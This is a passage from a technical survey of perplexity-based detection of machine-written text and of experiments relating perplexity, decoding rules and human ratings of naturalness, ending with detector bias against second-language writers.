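where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$, and its trace adds up the curvature in all directions. At a peak, the ground falls away on every side, the trace is negative and the discrepancy is positive. On a slope, the steps up and the steps down cancel. Texts are not points in a continuous space, so the formula applies only as far as T5's rewrites behave like small steps in meaning. Two results support that reading, since larger versions of T5 gave better detection and filling the gaps with random words gave poor detection.

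The peak is only local, because a model that samples freely almost never produces its most probable text, as the coin example showed. A simpler explanation for the drop in probability is that the rewrite replaces some of the model's words with T5's, while the rest of the passage still continues from the original words. Human text already contains words the model would not have chosen, so replacing some of them with T5's makes little difference on average.

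Mitchell and colleagues tested DetectGPT on five open models with between 1.5 and 20 billion parameters. They gave each model the first 30 tokens of a human text, let it continue at a temperature of 1, and used the same model for scoring. Averaged over the five models, raw log probability reached an AUROC of 0.83 on news articles, 0.82 on Wikipedia paragraphs and 0.95 on short stories, while DetectGPT reached 0.97, 0.92 and 0.97. The main reported result is for news generated by GPT-NeoX, the largest of the five, where DetectGPT reached 0.95 and the best earlier method 0.81. On stories, where raw log probability already worked well, DetectGPT's gain was small, and it did worse on those generated by GPT-NeoX.

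On news, machine text had a higher raw probability than human text in about five out of six comparisons. This is surprising because the machine text was sampled from base models at a temperature of 1, where calibration would predict little gap. Mitchell and colleagues also tested the average entropy of the model's predictions along each text, and found it slightly higher for machine text on news and Wikipedia. When a model scores its own free samples, their expected surprisal equals that entropy. The gap must therefore come mostly from the human text, whose surprisal was higher than the entropy of the models' predictions implied.

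Calibration holds only for text like the training data, which may explain the result, though the experiment did not test this. The scores on news are consistent with this explanation. Raw probability had an AUROC of 0.86 for GPT-2 but only 0.77 for GPT-NeoX, as expected if part of the gap between human and machine text reflects what a smaller scorer has failed to learn about human writing.

Sharper decoding widened the perplexity gap between machine and human text, as theory predicts. When the five models used nucleus sampling with p = 0.96, the AUROC of raw probability on news rose from 0.83 to 0.92, while DetectGPT's rose only from 0.97 to 0.98. A perplexity score therefore depends much more than DetectGPT's comparison with rewrites on decoding settings, which a reader of the text cannot see.

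DetectGPT performed worse when the scoring model was not the model that wrote the text, so the discrepancy partly measures whether a particular model wrote it. Mitchell and colleagues describe models that imitate people imperfectly as implicitly watermarking themselves. DetectGPT needs about a hundred extra passes through the scoring model for each text.

### Fast-DetectGPT and the expected surprisal

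*Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) removed the rewriting. It keeps the passage fixed and considers which other tokens a model could have put at each position. *Glimpse* (2024), which adapts the method to models whose full probabilities are private, gives the example of a text that begins "President". A model might give "Joe" a probability of 0.37, "Biden" 0.24 and "Donald" 0.11, so their surprisals are 0.99, 1.43 and 2.21 nats. The detector compares the surprisal of the token that appeared with those of such alternatives.

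The alternatives come from a sampling model $r$, and the scoring model $q$ evaluates them. Each alternative depends only on the tokens that precede it in the real passage, so one pass through each model is enough for any number of samples, and the default is 10,000. Bao and colleagues also found that the average has an exact formula, which makes sampling unnecessary. If $\mu$ is the average log probability of the alternatives over the whole passage and $\sigma$ their standard deviation, the score is

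$$d(x) = \frac{\log q(x) - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \sum_j \sum_v r(v \mid x_{<j})\,\log q(v \mid x_{<j})$$

where $j$ runs over the positions in the passage and $v$ over the vocabulary. If the same model does both jobs, $-\mu$ is the sum of the entropies of its predictions, and the numerator is the total surprisal that the model expected minus the total surprisal that it met.

Likelihood and entropy are both old detectors, and neither is very good alone. On text from five open models, with the source model as the scorer, raw likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.868, and entropy had 0.505, which is no better than guessing. Combining them and dividing by $\sigma$ raised the AUROC to 0.989. Entropy helps because it measures how hard the text was to predict, and subtracting that difficulty removes most of the errors that likelihood makes.

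Bao and colleagues report values near 3 for machine text and near 0 for human text. Detection depends only on the distance between the two, because the position of zero depends on the set-up. If a model samples freely and then scores its own text, machine text must average zero, because each token comes from the same distribution as the alternatives. Human text must then fall below zero. Values near 3 imply either sharper decoding or a sampling model that differs from the scorer, as in the tests where the source was unknown.

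The method took 233 seconds on a set of texts that took DetectGPT 79,113 seconds, or about 22 hours, which makes it roughly 340 times faster. It was also more accurate:

| Source of the machine text | Raw likelihood | DetectGPT | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models, source model as scorer | 0.868 | 0.955 | 0.989 |
| ChatGPT, other models as scorers | 0.936 | 0.822 | 0.962 |
| GPT-4, other models as scorers | 0.821 | 0.623 | 0.906 |

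Raw likelihood beat DetectGPT by a wide margin on ChatGPT and GPT-4 text, although it had lost to DetectGPT on the open models. Unlike the open-model tests, these used a small scorer unrelated to the source model, and the source was an instruction-tuned assistant. The mismatched scorer seems to hurt DetectGPT more than raw likelihood. Raw likelihood probably benefits from instruction tuning, which tends to lower a model's entropy and so gives its text low perplexity even under an unrelated scorer. Bao and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

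An AUROC of 0.96 does not determine how many people a detector would falsely accuse. Fast-DetectGPT caught 87% of stories by ChatGPT at a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of human texts. To catch 89% of stories by GPT-4, it had to falsely flag nearly 10% of human texts.

### Binoculars and the missing prompt

The capybara paragraph that GPT-4 wrote had a high perplexity because the detector could not see the request that made it predictable. Hans and colleagues designed Binoculars with this problem in mind. It uses two closely related models that share a tokenizer, and divides the text's log-perplexity by a second quantity that they call cross-perplexity:

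$$B(x) = \frac{-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i}\log q(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i}\sum_{v} r(v \mid x_{<i})\,\log q(v \mid x_{<i})}$$

In the standard version, the scoring model $q$ is Falcon-7B-Instruct and the second model $r$ is its base model, Falcon-7B. The numerator is the text's log-perplexity under $q$. The denominator is the average surprisal under $q$ of next tokens sampled from $r$ at each position, given the real text up to that point. A ratio below 1 means that the text is more predictable to $q$ than tokens sampled from $r$ would be on average. Human texts average around 1, and Binoculars labels a text as machine-made when its ratio is below 0.901.

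The capybara paragraph had a log-perplexity of 2.20 and a ratio of 0.73, so its cross-perplexity was about 3.0. The paragraph was hard to predict, but words chosen by a model after the same openings would have been even harder to predict. At that cross-perplexity, Binoculars would have classified the paragraph as human only if its log-perplexity had exceeded 2.7. DetectGPT gave it a score of 0.14, below a threshold of 0.17, and wrongly classified it as human. GPTZero, a commercial detector, gave a 49.71% probability that a machine wrote it.

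Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT both use log-perplexity and cross-perplexity. In Fast-DetectGPT, the average $\mu$ divided by the number of tokens is the cross-perplexity with its sign reversed, so the numerator per token is cross-perplexity minus log-perplexity. For the capybara paragraph, that difference is about 0.8 nats. Fast-DetectGPT scales the difference by the spread of the alternatives, while Binoculars takes the ratio of log-perplexity to cross-perplexity. Two groups arrived at nearly the same formula, which is some evidence that the baseline matters more than how it is applied.

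Dividing by the baseline removes the part of the score that comes from the subject, the genre and the unseen request, to the extent that they make the next token hard for any writer to predict. The correction is only partial, because if the hidden request calls for one specific word where the scorer assigns high probability to another, that word raises the numerator but leaves the baseline at that position unchanged. Still, style requests had little effect on detection when Hans and colleagues asked a Llama 2 chat model to write like Carl Sagan, to avoid robotic wording, or to write like a pirate. The pirate style had the largest effect, reducing the detection rate by only 1%.

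Hans and colleagues designed Binoculars around the point, which they call well known, that perplexity is insufficient by itself. A person and a language model can produce texts with the same perplexity, because one may be an easy passage with unusual word choices and the other a hard passage with predictable ones. The ratio separates these cases, but like perplexity, it doesn't measure naturalness. Both of its terms come from models, so a low ratio shows only that the words are close to those a language model would choose in that context.

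Reasoning traces have the same problem. If training moves from school arithmetic to research mathematics, the average perplexity of the traces can rise with no change in how the model writes. Scoring traces on the same problems at every checkpoint, with the problem in the scorer's context, removes much of this effect. Dividing by a baseline also helps, but it could hide part of what a monitor is meant to detect, because odd wording early in a trace tends to make the scorer less certain about what comes next, which raises the baseline along with the perplexity.

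Hans and colleagues argue that detectors should be judged at very low false-positive rates, since the worst harm comes from falsely accusing a human writer. They fixed the rate at 0.01%, or one human text in 10,000, and found AUROC a poor guide to performance at rates below 1%. On news, creative writing and student essays, Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT's texts at that rate without being tuned on any ChatGPT text. On a large collection of answers to varied instructions, with one fixed threshold, it detected 92% of GPT-3's answers and 89.57% of GPT-4's.

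Detection was weaker on short texts. In Urdu, Russian, Bulgarian and Arabic, the detector rarely flagged human writing but often missed machine text. Hans and colleagues suspect that the Falcon models are too weak in these languages to provide a good baseline. They did not test source code or text written to evade detection. They also report that some human texts, such as the US Constitution, get machine-like scores.

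### Results on newer models and altered text

Unaltered machine text still has low perplexity in newer tests. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a benchmark on two collections of questions and answers, the median perplexity of machine text was 0.24 to 0.45 times that of human text under scorers from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families. A detector that used perplexity alone had an AUROC of 0.891 to 0.931, which means that in 7% to 11% of random pairs of one human and one machine text, the human text looks more machine-like. The choice of scorer made little difference. The largest GPT-2 did slightly better than the smallest on one collection and slightly worse on the other.

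The detectors with a baseline do better on such text. *ARB* (2026) tested detectors on human writing and text straight from a model, allowing them to wrongly flag 1% of human texts. Fast-DetectGPT caught 91.2% of the machine texts and Binoculars 93.5%. RADAR, which relies on adversarial training, caught 66.8%, and two older classifiers caught under 2%.

*DetectRL-X* (2026) included text by DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Qwen-Max. On a harder task with three categories of text instead of two, Binoculars scored well above Fast-DetectGPT for all four generators. Researchers have also replaced the scoring models, so results for "Binoculars" from different papers are hard to compare. *SPADE* (2026), for example, runs both methods with pairs from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families as well as the original Falcon pair.

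Altering machine-written text hurts detection far more than changing the model that generated it. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026) tested two configurations of Binoculars on direct, paraphrased and slightly perturbed output. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) randomly replaced between 5% and 50% of the tokens in machine texts. The AUROC figures from both papers are below. Ranking texts by raw log-likelihood per token is the same as ranking them by perplexity.

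| Text | Raw log-likelihood | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct output (*Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model*) | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.97 and 0.99 |
| Paraphrased output (same paper) | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.79 and 0.91 |
| Disturbed output (same paper) | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.67 and 0.89 |
| Clean output (*Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*) | 0.87 | – | 0.98 |
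| Output with random token replacements (same paper) | 0.43 | – | 0.79 |

In the first of these papers, raw likelihood beat Fast-DetectGPT on direct output, so a baseline doesn't help in every set-up. Random errors make text look human to a raw-likelihood detector. Random replacement pushed its detection score below 0.5, so the damaged machine texts looked more human than the human texts did. In a reasoning trace, a modest share of stray tokens could likewise raise the text's perplexity above the human range.

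Capping the influence of extreme values on the Binoculars score restored most of the lost accuracy. AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.95 under random replacement and fell by only 0.001 on clean text. Most of the damage therefore came from a few extremely improbable tokens, since a single odd word can dominate an average.

Short texts are the hardest case. In *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) extracted the facts from each of 3,000 real social-media posts about nine disasters and had a Qwen2.5-7B model, fine-tuned for the task, write a new post from them. They then tested Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars and language-model judges in fourteen configurations. AUROC ranged from 0.402 to 0.517, and at a threshold set to keep false accusations low, the best configuration caught 3.6% of the machine posts. Those posts were short, informal and written by a specially trained model, and the experiment doesn't show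 which of these factors defeated the detectors.

Prompting can also bring machine text closer to human text. Thorat and Caines (2025), in *DACTYL*, collected texts from models prompted with one or more human examples, and found that many existing detectors struggled with them. They also note that Binoculars gives machine text the lower score, so anyone who wants higher scores to mean "machine" has to reverse the sign.

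That trap may explain a result in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), which used texts from M4, a collection on which Hans and colleagues had reported good results. On 200 samples, average perplexity under GPT-2 was 30.2 for machine text and 40.0 for human text, the usual direction. Yet the paper reports an AUC of only 0.217 for Binoculars. An AUC so far below 0.5 suggests that the score is useful but its sign was reversed, in which case the correct AUC would be 0.783. The paper doesn't offer this explanation, and the method may also have failed on these texts.

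The researchers also compressed each of the same samples with Gzip, which saves space by finding repeated strings. The machine texts shrank to 58.7% of their original size and the human texts to 54.1%. Short files compress poorly, but unless the machine samples were shorter, they contained less repetition than the human ones, so repetition cannot explain their low perplexity. The paper suggests that models choose safe continuations but draw on a wider vocabulary than people do.

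Most language models write from left to right, one token at a time, and a scoring model computes perplexity in the same order. Diffusion language models start from a sequence of blanks and fill them in over many steps, in an order that depends on the model's confidence. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) compared LLaDA, a diffusion model, with a Llama model on scientific abstracts. Tools like GPTZero look for low perplexity and for little variation in perplexity between sentences. According to the paper, detectors that rely on these signals often fail on diffusion output, whose perplexity and variation are closer to those of human text.

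## Experiments on text generation and readers' ratings

Detection tests usually compare finished systems that differ in model, tuning and decoding rule all at once. Text generation experiments can keep the model fixed and change only the decoding rule, which shows how much of the perplexity gap comes from how a system picks its tokens. Several of these experiments also had people rate the output, which gives direct evidence of whether readers find text with a given perplexity natural.

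### Perplexity by decoding rule

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, gave GPT-2 Large the opening of a web page, at most 40 tokens long, and let it continue for up to 200 tokens. They generated 5,000 passages and computed their perplexity under the same model. Besides the rules already described, they tested beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts at each step, here 16, and extends all of them. They counted a passage as looping if it ended with the same phrase three or more times in a row.

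| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Greedy choice | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Top-k (k = 40) at temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Top-k (k = 40) | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% |
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Nucleus sampling (p = 0.95) | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Top-k (k = 640) | 13.82 | 0.28% |
| Pure sampling (temperature 1, no cut-off) | 22.73 | 0.22% |

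Changing only the decoding rule varied the perplexity of one model's text from 1.48 to 22.73, a range that includes the human figure. Greedy decoding and beam search scored about an eighth of the human figure. When beam search kept 64 or more partial texts, it usually ended the text immediately, because the most probable continuation it found was an empty one.

Pure sampling produced text with much higher perplexity than human text, which Holtzman and colleagues attribute to the "unreliable tail". At each step, tens of thousands of tokens have a tiny probability each but a sizeable probability together. If the tail held 5% of the probability, a 200-token passage would contain about ten tokens from it, and each one would make the context stranger for the tokens that follow. One of their samples continues a news report about stranded whales and mentions an "umidauda migration", though no such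 animal exists. Nucleus sampling cuts off the tail. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) later offered a theoretical reason why this helps. It proves that discarding every token below some probability can guarantee that the remaining tokens all have a nonzero probability in the true distribution.

In DetectGPT's tests on news, text from pure sampling usually scored lower than human text, the opposite of Holtzman and colleagues' result. Their human passages came from a held-out part of the web collection on which GPT-2 trained, so the scorer had learned that kind of writing well. This fits the suggestion that much of the gap on news arose because the human text was unfamiliar to the scorer, although the two experiments also used different models and prompts.

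Holtzman and colleagues argue that a good decoding rule should produce text with a perplexity close to that of human text, though they don't treat a matching score as enough. A high temperature or a large k can raise perplexity to the human level, but the text becomes incoherent because the rule allows unsuitable tokens wherever the model is nearly certain.

### The repetition loop

Almost three quarters of the passages generated by greedy decoding ended in a loop. Holtzman and colleagues found that each time a phrase repeats, GPT-2 gives it a higher probability of repeating again. This held for the vast majority of the phrases they tried, whatever the length, and even for phrases sampled at random instead of taken from human text.

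Greedy decoding cannot leave a loop once every token of the repeated phrase is the most probable next token. Sampling can, but a low temperature makes escape less likely. If each token of a five-token phrase has a probability of 0.9 and a single alternative has the other 0.1, sampling at a temperature of 1 repeats the phrase 59% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, each 0.9 becomes about 0.988, and the phrase repeats 94% of the time.

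Repeating a phrase in a loop greatly lowers a passage's perplexity. If the first 40 tokens of a 200-token passage average 2.5 nats, which is ordinary prose for GPT-2, and the other 160 repeat a phrase at 0.05 nats each, the whole passage averages 0.54 nats, for a perplexity of 1.7. The passage is obviously defective to a reader, but its perplexity is far below that of any normal writing, so a monitor that looks only for rises in perplexity would miss it.

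Human writers seldom make every word predictable. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is intrinsic to language because people avoid stating the obvious, and that larger models trained in the same way will therefore not fix the problem. Part of this pattern would appear even if people didn't avoid the obvious, because typical text from any random source is less probable than the most probable text, as with the coin flips. The conjecture may still explain why human writing has as much entropy as it does.

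### Ratings that rise and then fall

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, measured how perplexity relates to perceived quality. They chose 100 machine-written continuations with widely varying total log probabilities and had a pool of 146 crowdworkers rate them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". The average rating rose with log probability up to −58.09 and then fell, a decline they call the likelihood trap.

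In Zhang and colleagues' examples, a sensible continuation of an opening about the Atlanta Falcons football team had a log probability of −74, while one at −14 repeated the opening almost word for word. For an opening about a telephone menu, a sensible continuation had a log probability of −86, one at −23 also repeated the opening, and one at −229 was a string of garbled names. If these continuations had 30 tokens, the length used in the main study, the best-rated log probability corresponds to 1.94 nats per token, or a perplexity of about 7. The two sensible examples would have perplexities of about 12 and 18.

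The position of the peak is only approximate, because there were 100 continuations and each plotted point is an average over five of them. It also varies with the opening, so no single perplexity marks the point where text becomes too predictable. For some openings, nearly all of GPT-2's samples had a log probability below −58.09, while for others a cut-off there would have removed almost half the samples and left only the worse ones.

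The main study compared 20 combinations of decoding rule and setting on 48 openings. It collected over 38,000 paired ratings of nearly 10,000 continuations, each 30 tokens long. Sampling straight from the model had the highest entropy and the lowest ratings. The rules got similar ratings when their settings allowed a lot of variety, but when the settings allowed little, raters preferred nucleus sampling to top-k, and top-k to a lowered temperature. Raters agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.196 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but a second group of raters ranked the rules the same way.

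Zhang and colleagues also paired continuations that had the same total probability, one from a particular decoding rule and the other from free sampling. Since all continuations had the same length, the two in each pair also had the same perplexity. Raters still clearly preferred those written at a temperature of 0.7, but the difference was less clear for the other rules. The researchers then built a method that sampled whole continuations and favored the more probable ones, up to a cut-off that kept it out of the trap. At similar levels of variety, raters liked its output less than that of the temperature, top-k and nucleus rules.

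These two results cast doubt on the idea that setting a text's perplexity sets its quality. *Mirostat* (2020) describes a decoding algorithm based on this idea, which adjusts its sampling during generation to keep perplexity near a target. This can keep text from becoming repetitive or nonsensical, but between those extremes, two texts with the same perplexity can still differ in quality.

### The expected amount of information

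Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, proposed an explanation for the rise and fall. Their expected information hypothesis is that text which seems human usually carries about as much information as the average text in the language:

$$H(p) - \varepsilon \;\le\; -\log p(y) \;\le\; H(p) + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is a whole text, $p$ is the distribution of human texts, and $\varepsilon$ is some small margin. Text with less information is dull, and text with more is hard to follow. (Reading-time research links a word's surprisal to the effort of processing it, which is a separate question from whether the word seems natural.)

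The experiment used a model's probabilities in place of $p$. For stories the model was GPT-2 fine-tuned on story prompts, and for news summaries it was BART trained on news articles. For each prompt, the researchers estimated the entropy from 100 unrestricted samples, then generated texts with several decoding rules. Five people rated each text from 0 to 7. The criteria for stories were fluency and naturalness, so this is one of the few experiments to measure naturalness directly.

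The human-written story came first in 47% of cases and tied for first in another 16%. Both the human stories and the best-rated machine stories had information content close to the model's entropy, while the worst-rated machine stories had much less. Texts whose information content was within one standard deviation of the entropy received significantly higher ratings than texts outside that range.

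The experiment is good evidence that overly predictable stories read badly, but it provides little evidence about overly surprising ones. Most decoding rules favor probable tokens, so fewer than 5% of the rated texts carried more information than the range proposed in the hypothesis.

Free sampling is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. By definition, the average information in a model's free samples is about equal to the model's entropy. When that entropy is used to estimate the entropy of human language, the samples therefore fall in the range where the hypothesis places good text. Yet Zhang and colleagues' raters ranked them last. One possible reason is that the model's entropy can be a poor estimate, as in Holtzman and colleagues' experiment, where free samples had almost twice the perplexity of human text. Another is that the right amount of information is necessary but not sufficient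 for good text. Meister and colleagues' wording fits this weaker claim, since they say that human-like text has the expected amount of information, not that all text with that amount is human-like.

An average over a whole text can also hide defects that a reader would notice. *Locally Typical Sampling* argues that good writing would not offset a nearly impossible word in its first half, such as a grammatical error, with extremely predictable words in its second half. The two could cancel out in the perplexity, but a reader would still see the error. This argument need not conflict with Holtzman and colleagues' observation that the probability of human text fluctuates from word to word. The expected surprisal also changes from word to word, so an improbable word can still have a surprisal close to the expected value.

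### Text that fools readers and text that fools machines

A detector and a reader can disagree about which text looks most machine-made. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) compared three ways of sampling from GPT-2 Large, each starting from a single word of web text. For each method, they trained BERT to tell generated passages from human ones, using 250,000 of each. The human judges were university students who had worked through ten examples as a group. The table gives the accuracy on passages of 192 tokens, where guessing would score 50%.

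| Decoding rule | Students | Trained BERT | Word counts only | Total probability only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k (k = 40) | 64% | 88% | 79% | 61% |
| Nucleus sampling (p = 0.96) | 77% | 81% | 60% | 63% |
| Pure sampling | 71% | 79% | 59% | 65% |

Top-k text was the hardest for students to detect and the easiest for BERT. Because the model chooses from only 40 candidates at each step, it rarely makes odd choices that a person would notice, but it overuses common words. For the first generated word, about 500 tokens accounted for 80% of the probability under top-k, compared with at least 1,100 in human text. Few readers would notice this imbalance in one passage, but a classifier that only counts words detects much of it.

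A threshold on total probability reached only 61% to 65% accuracy throughout. A classifier that used the ranks of the words, as GLTR does, had an AUC between 0.52 and 0.56, compared with the 0.87 that Gehrmann and colleagues had reported in the original test of GLTR. Ippolito and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the human text resembled GPT-2's training data in their experiment but not in the original test. If so, a perplexity detector partly picks up whether the human text resembles the scoring model's training data.

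The BERT detectors seem to have learned features of the decoding method as much as features of machine-written text in general. A detector trained on top-k text was 43.8% accurate on text from pure sampling, which is worse than guessing.

The students relied on other clues. They caught passages that drifted off topic or stated falsehoods, such as one that described Atlanta as the information hub of the nation's capital. They also mistook human passages for machine text when the removal of web formatting had left errors. Two randomly chosen raters agreed on only 59% of passages. Crowdworkers without the training session were right about half the time, much like the students in the GLTR study before they saw the colors.

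### Why ratings and probabilities belong together

Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, explain why neither human ratings nor perplexity is enough on its own. A reader who sees one sentence at a time cannot tell that a model would write the same sentence every time, so a program that always returned one excellent sentence copied from a human would get perfect ratings. Perplexity can miss bad sentences, because a model can give high probability to human text and still write one now and then without much effect on its score.

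The best possible detector needs a text's probability under both the model and the human distribution. The human probability is unknown, so the HUSE score uses a rating instead. Twenty crowdworkers rated how typical each sentence was, and on Reddit comments the average rating had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often the sentence occurred. HUSE is twice the error rate of a classifier that uses the model probability and the average rating. It is 0 if the classifier is always right and 1 if it can do no better than guess. In the ideal case, it equals one minus the total variation distance that limits detectors in Sadasivan and colleagues' theorem.

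One model wrote headlines for short news stories, and a classifier tried to tell them from human headlines. Lowering the model's temperature made this harder with readers' ratings alone, but easier with both the ratings and the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the classifier was wrong 29% of the time with ratings alone and 26.5% with both. At 0.7, the headlines looked much better to people, and the error with ratings alone rose to 46%, which is close to guessing. Adding the probabilities reduced it to 13%.

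One story reported that the Buffalo Bills had sacked Tom Donahoe, their president and general manager. The human headline was "NFL's Bills shake up front office", while the model's more literal headline was that the Bills had sacked their president and general manager. Readers rated the two equally natural, with an average of 4.3 each, but the human headline had a much higher perplexity. The model gave it an extremely low probability because "front office" is an unusual way to describe the two jobs.

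Holtzman and colleagues used the same score, with 20 ratings for each of 200 passages per decoding rule. Nucleus sampling scored 0.97, top-k with 640 candidates 0.94, pure sampling 0.67, and top-k with 40 candidates 0.19. Top-k with 40 candidates had fooled Ippolito and colleagues' students most often. The scores for the truncated rules are approximate because those rules give zero probability to the tokens they cut off, so the researchers mixed in 10% of the model's original probabilities.

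### How tuning narrows a model's choices

Unlike GPT-2, the models whose output most people now read have been tuned. Developers usually follow supervised fine-tuning with preference tuning, which trains the model towards the answers that people prefer in comparisons. One method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains directly on the compared pairs. Another, proximal policy optimization (PPO), is a form of reinforcement learning that usually relies on a second model trained to predict people's preferences.

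Cao and colleagues found lower entropy after instruction tuning but could not say which part of the training caused it. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) also measured models at intermediate stages of training. They used the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy of a model's predictions along its own text. For long texts, this is nearly the same as the perplexity of a model's own samples under its own sampling probabilities. With nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, the tuned Llama models had branching factors two to five times smaller than those of their base models, and the drop at the first few tokens could be as large as 12 to 1.2.

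In one publicly released series of models, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor on a story-writing task from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO then reduced it to 2.17. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for 87% of the total drop, measured in nats. In the OLMo-2 models, whose intermediate versions are also public, supervised fine-tuning caused the larger drop at 7 billion parameters (42.3%, against 20.5% for DPO), while DPO did at 13 billion (25.6%, against 14.9%).

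Raters who see one answer at a time cannot reward variety, as Hashimoto and colleagues pointed out. This can explain only the part of the drop that preference tuning causes, which was the smaller part in two of these three cases. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the objective is also a cause, because maximizing expected reward favors a few outcomes even when many are equally good.

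Yang and colleagues also found that the branching factor usually falls as a text grows, in both base and tuned models. When they replaced the start of a text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then declined again as the model continued. Cao and colleagues had measured an upward drift in base models. The results probably differ because of decoding. Cao and colleagues sampled from the full distribution, and a cut-off at p = 0.9 removes the rare tokens that they blamed for the rise. With the cut-off, generated text tends to become more predictable to the model that writes it.

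A further experiment suggests why tuned text often scores low under a base model too. Yang and colleagues had the base model Llama-3-70B write an answer, but whenever its most likely next word had a low probability, a much smaller tuned model supplied one word. The smaller model stepped in mostly near the start, and the base model's branching factor fell afterwards. They conclude that tuning mainly steers a model towards predictable kinds of text that the base model can already produce. If so, a base model scoring a text that opens in the style of an assistant will give high probability to much of the rest.

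Two papers find a similar loss in the variety of what models say, which is distinct from the entropy of their tokens. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) asked models for stories beginning "Once upon a time" and measured how much features such as the location varied. These features varied much less in stories from instruction-tuned models than in those from their base models, and in most of the model families they varied least in the larger tuned models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared sets of answers by meaning. Models that went through the usual training stages lost well over half of the base model's diversity on one of the paper's measures, whereas a model that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept a median of 94%. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always narrow a model's output, and its effect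 depends on the training that came before it.

### From stories to reasoning traces

In these experiments, perplexity indicates naturalness mainly at the extremes, and what counts as extreme depends on the model. At a perplexity of 1.50, GPT-2's output was mostly loops. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a branching factor of 1.28 while answering 78.5% of a set of science and mathematics questions correctly, so it was very unlikely to be looping. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the branching factor is measured after lowering the temperature and applying a cut-off. Still, a threshold that separated good from bad GPT-2 text would be unreliable for a newer model.

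Ratings of stories and web text are also a weak guide to reasoning traces. Zhang and colleagues' raters read 30 tokens and Ippolito and colleagues' students read 192, while a trace can run to thousands. The raters judged whether a passage was fluent, typical or probably human, and none of them had to follow an argument from its premises to its conclusion. A correct derivation might do badly on all of these judgments. It may repeat the same equation line after line with one term changed, which would look like a loop in a story but is useful in algebra.

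The expected information hypothesis would also need a new baseline for reasoning traces. Meister and colleagues could compare machine-written stories with human ones written for the same prompts. People rarely write down everything they think while solving a problem, and published solutions leave out the false starts, so it is unclear how much information a natural trace should carry. Legibility is easier to test directly. Researchers could repeat Zhang and colleagues' paired comparison with traces of equal perplexity and ask readers to find the step where the reasoning goes wrong.

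## Texts that break the rule

Perplexity-based detectors fail on particular kinds of text. Human writing can have the low perplexity typical of machine text because its author writes predictably or like the scoring model, or because the model memorized the text in training. Machine text has the higher perplexity typical of human prose if a prompt or a later edit moves it away from what the scoring model would write. Most known failures fit one of these descriptions, but the score alone rarely shows which.

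### Essays by second-language writers

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) reports a March 2023 test of seven public detectors on 91 essays for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The essays came from a Chinese education forum and dated from 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. On average, the detectors flagged 61.22% of them as machine-written, compared with 5.19% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. All seven flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and only two were flagged by none. Those 18 had significantly lower perplexity under GPT-2 XL than the other TOEFL essays.

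The two groups of writers differed in age and task as well as first language, so Liang and colleagues also tested the effect of vocabulary by having ChatGPT edit the essays. When it made the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, perplexity rose, the average false-positive rate fell from 61.22% to 11.77%, and only one essay was flagged by all seven detectors. When it simplified the eighth-graders' word choices to sound like a non-native speaker's, perplexity fell, and the rate at which detectors flagged the essays rose from 5.19% to 56.65%.

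The simplified essays are weaker evidence, because ChatGPT had reworded them and the detectors may have been picking up its wording. That objection doesn't apply to the enriched essays, which ChatGPT had also reworded, because the detectors flagged them far less often than the human-written originals.

Predictability explains the pattern well, because a writer who knows fewer words has fewer to choose from, which lowers the entropy, as it did for the formulaic writer in the three-word language. Liang and colleagues found a smaller effect among professionals. They scored the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted at ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline fell before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity, even after controlling for reviewers' ratings. The difference was only modestly significant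 (p = 0.033), and the country where an author works is a rough guide to their first language.

Hans and colleagues got a very different result with Binoculars, which divides a text's log-perplexity by a baseline computed with a second model. Binoculars correctly labeled as human 99.67% of essays from EssayForum, a website where English learners go to improve their academic writing. Its accuracy was the same on grammar-corrected versions of the essays, and the distribution of scores hardly changed.

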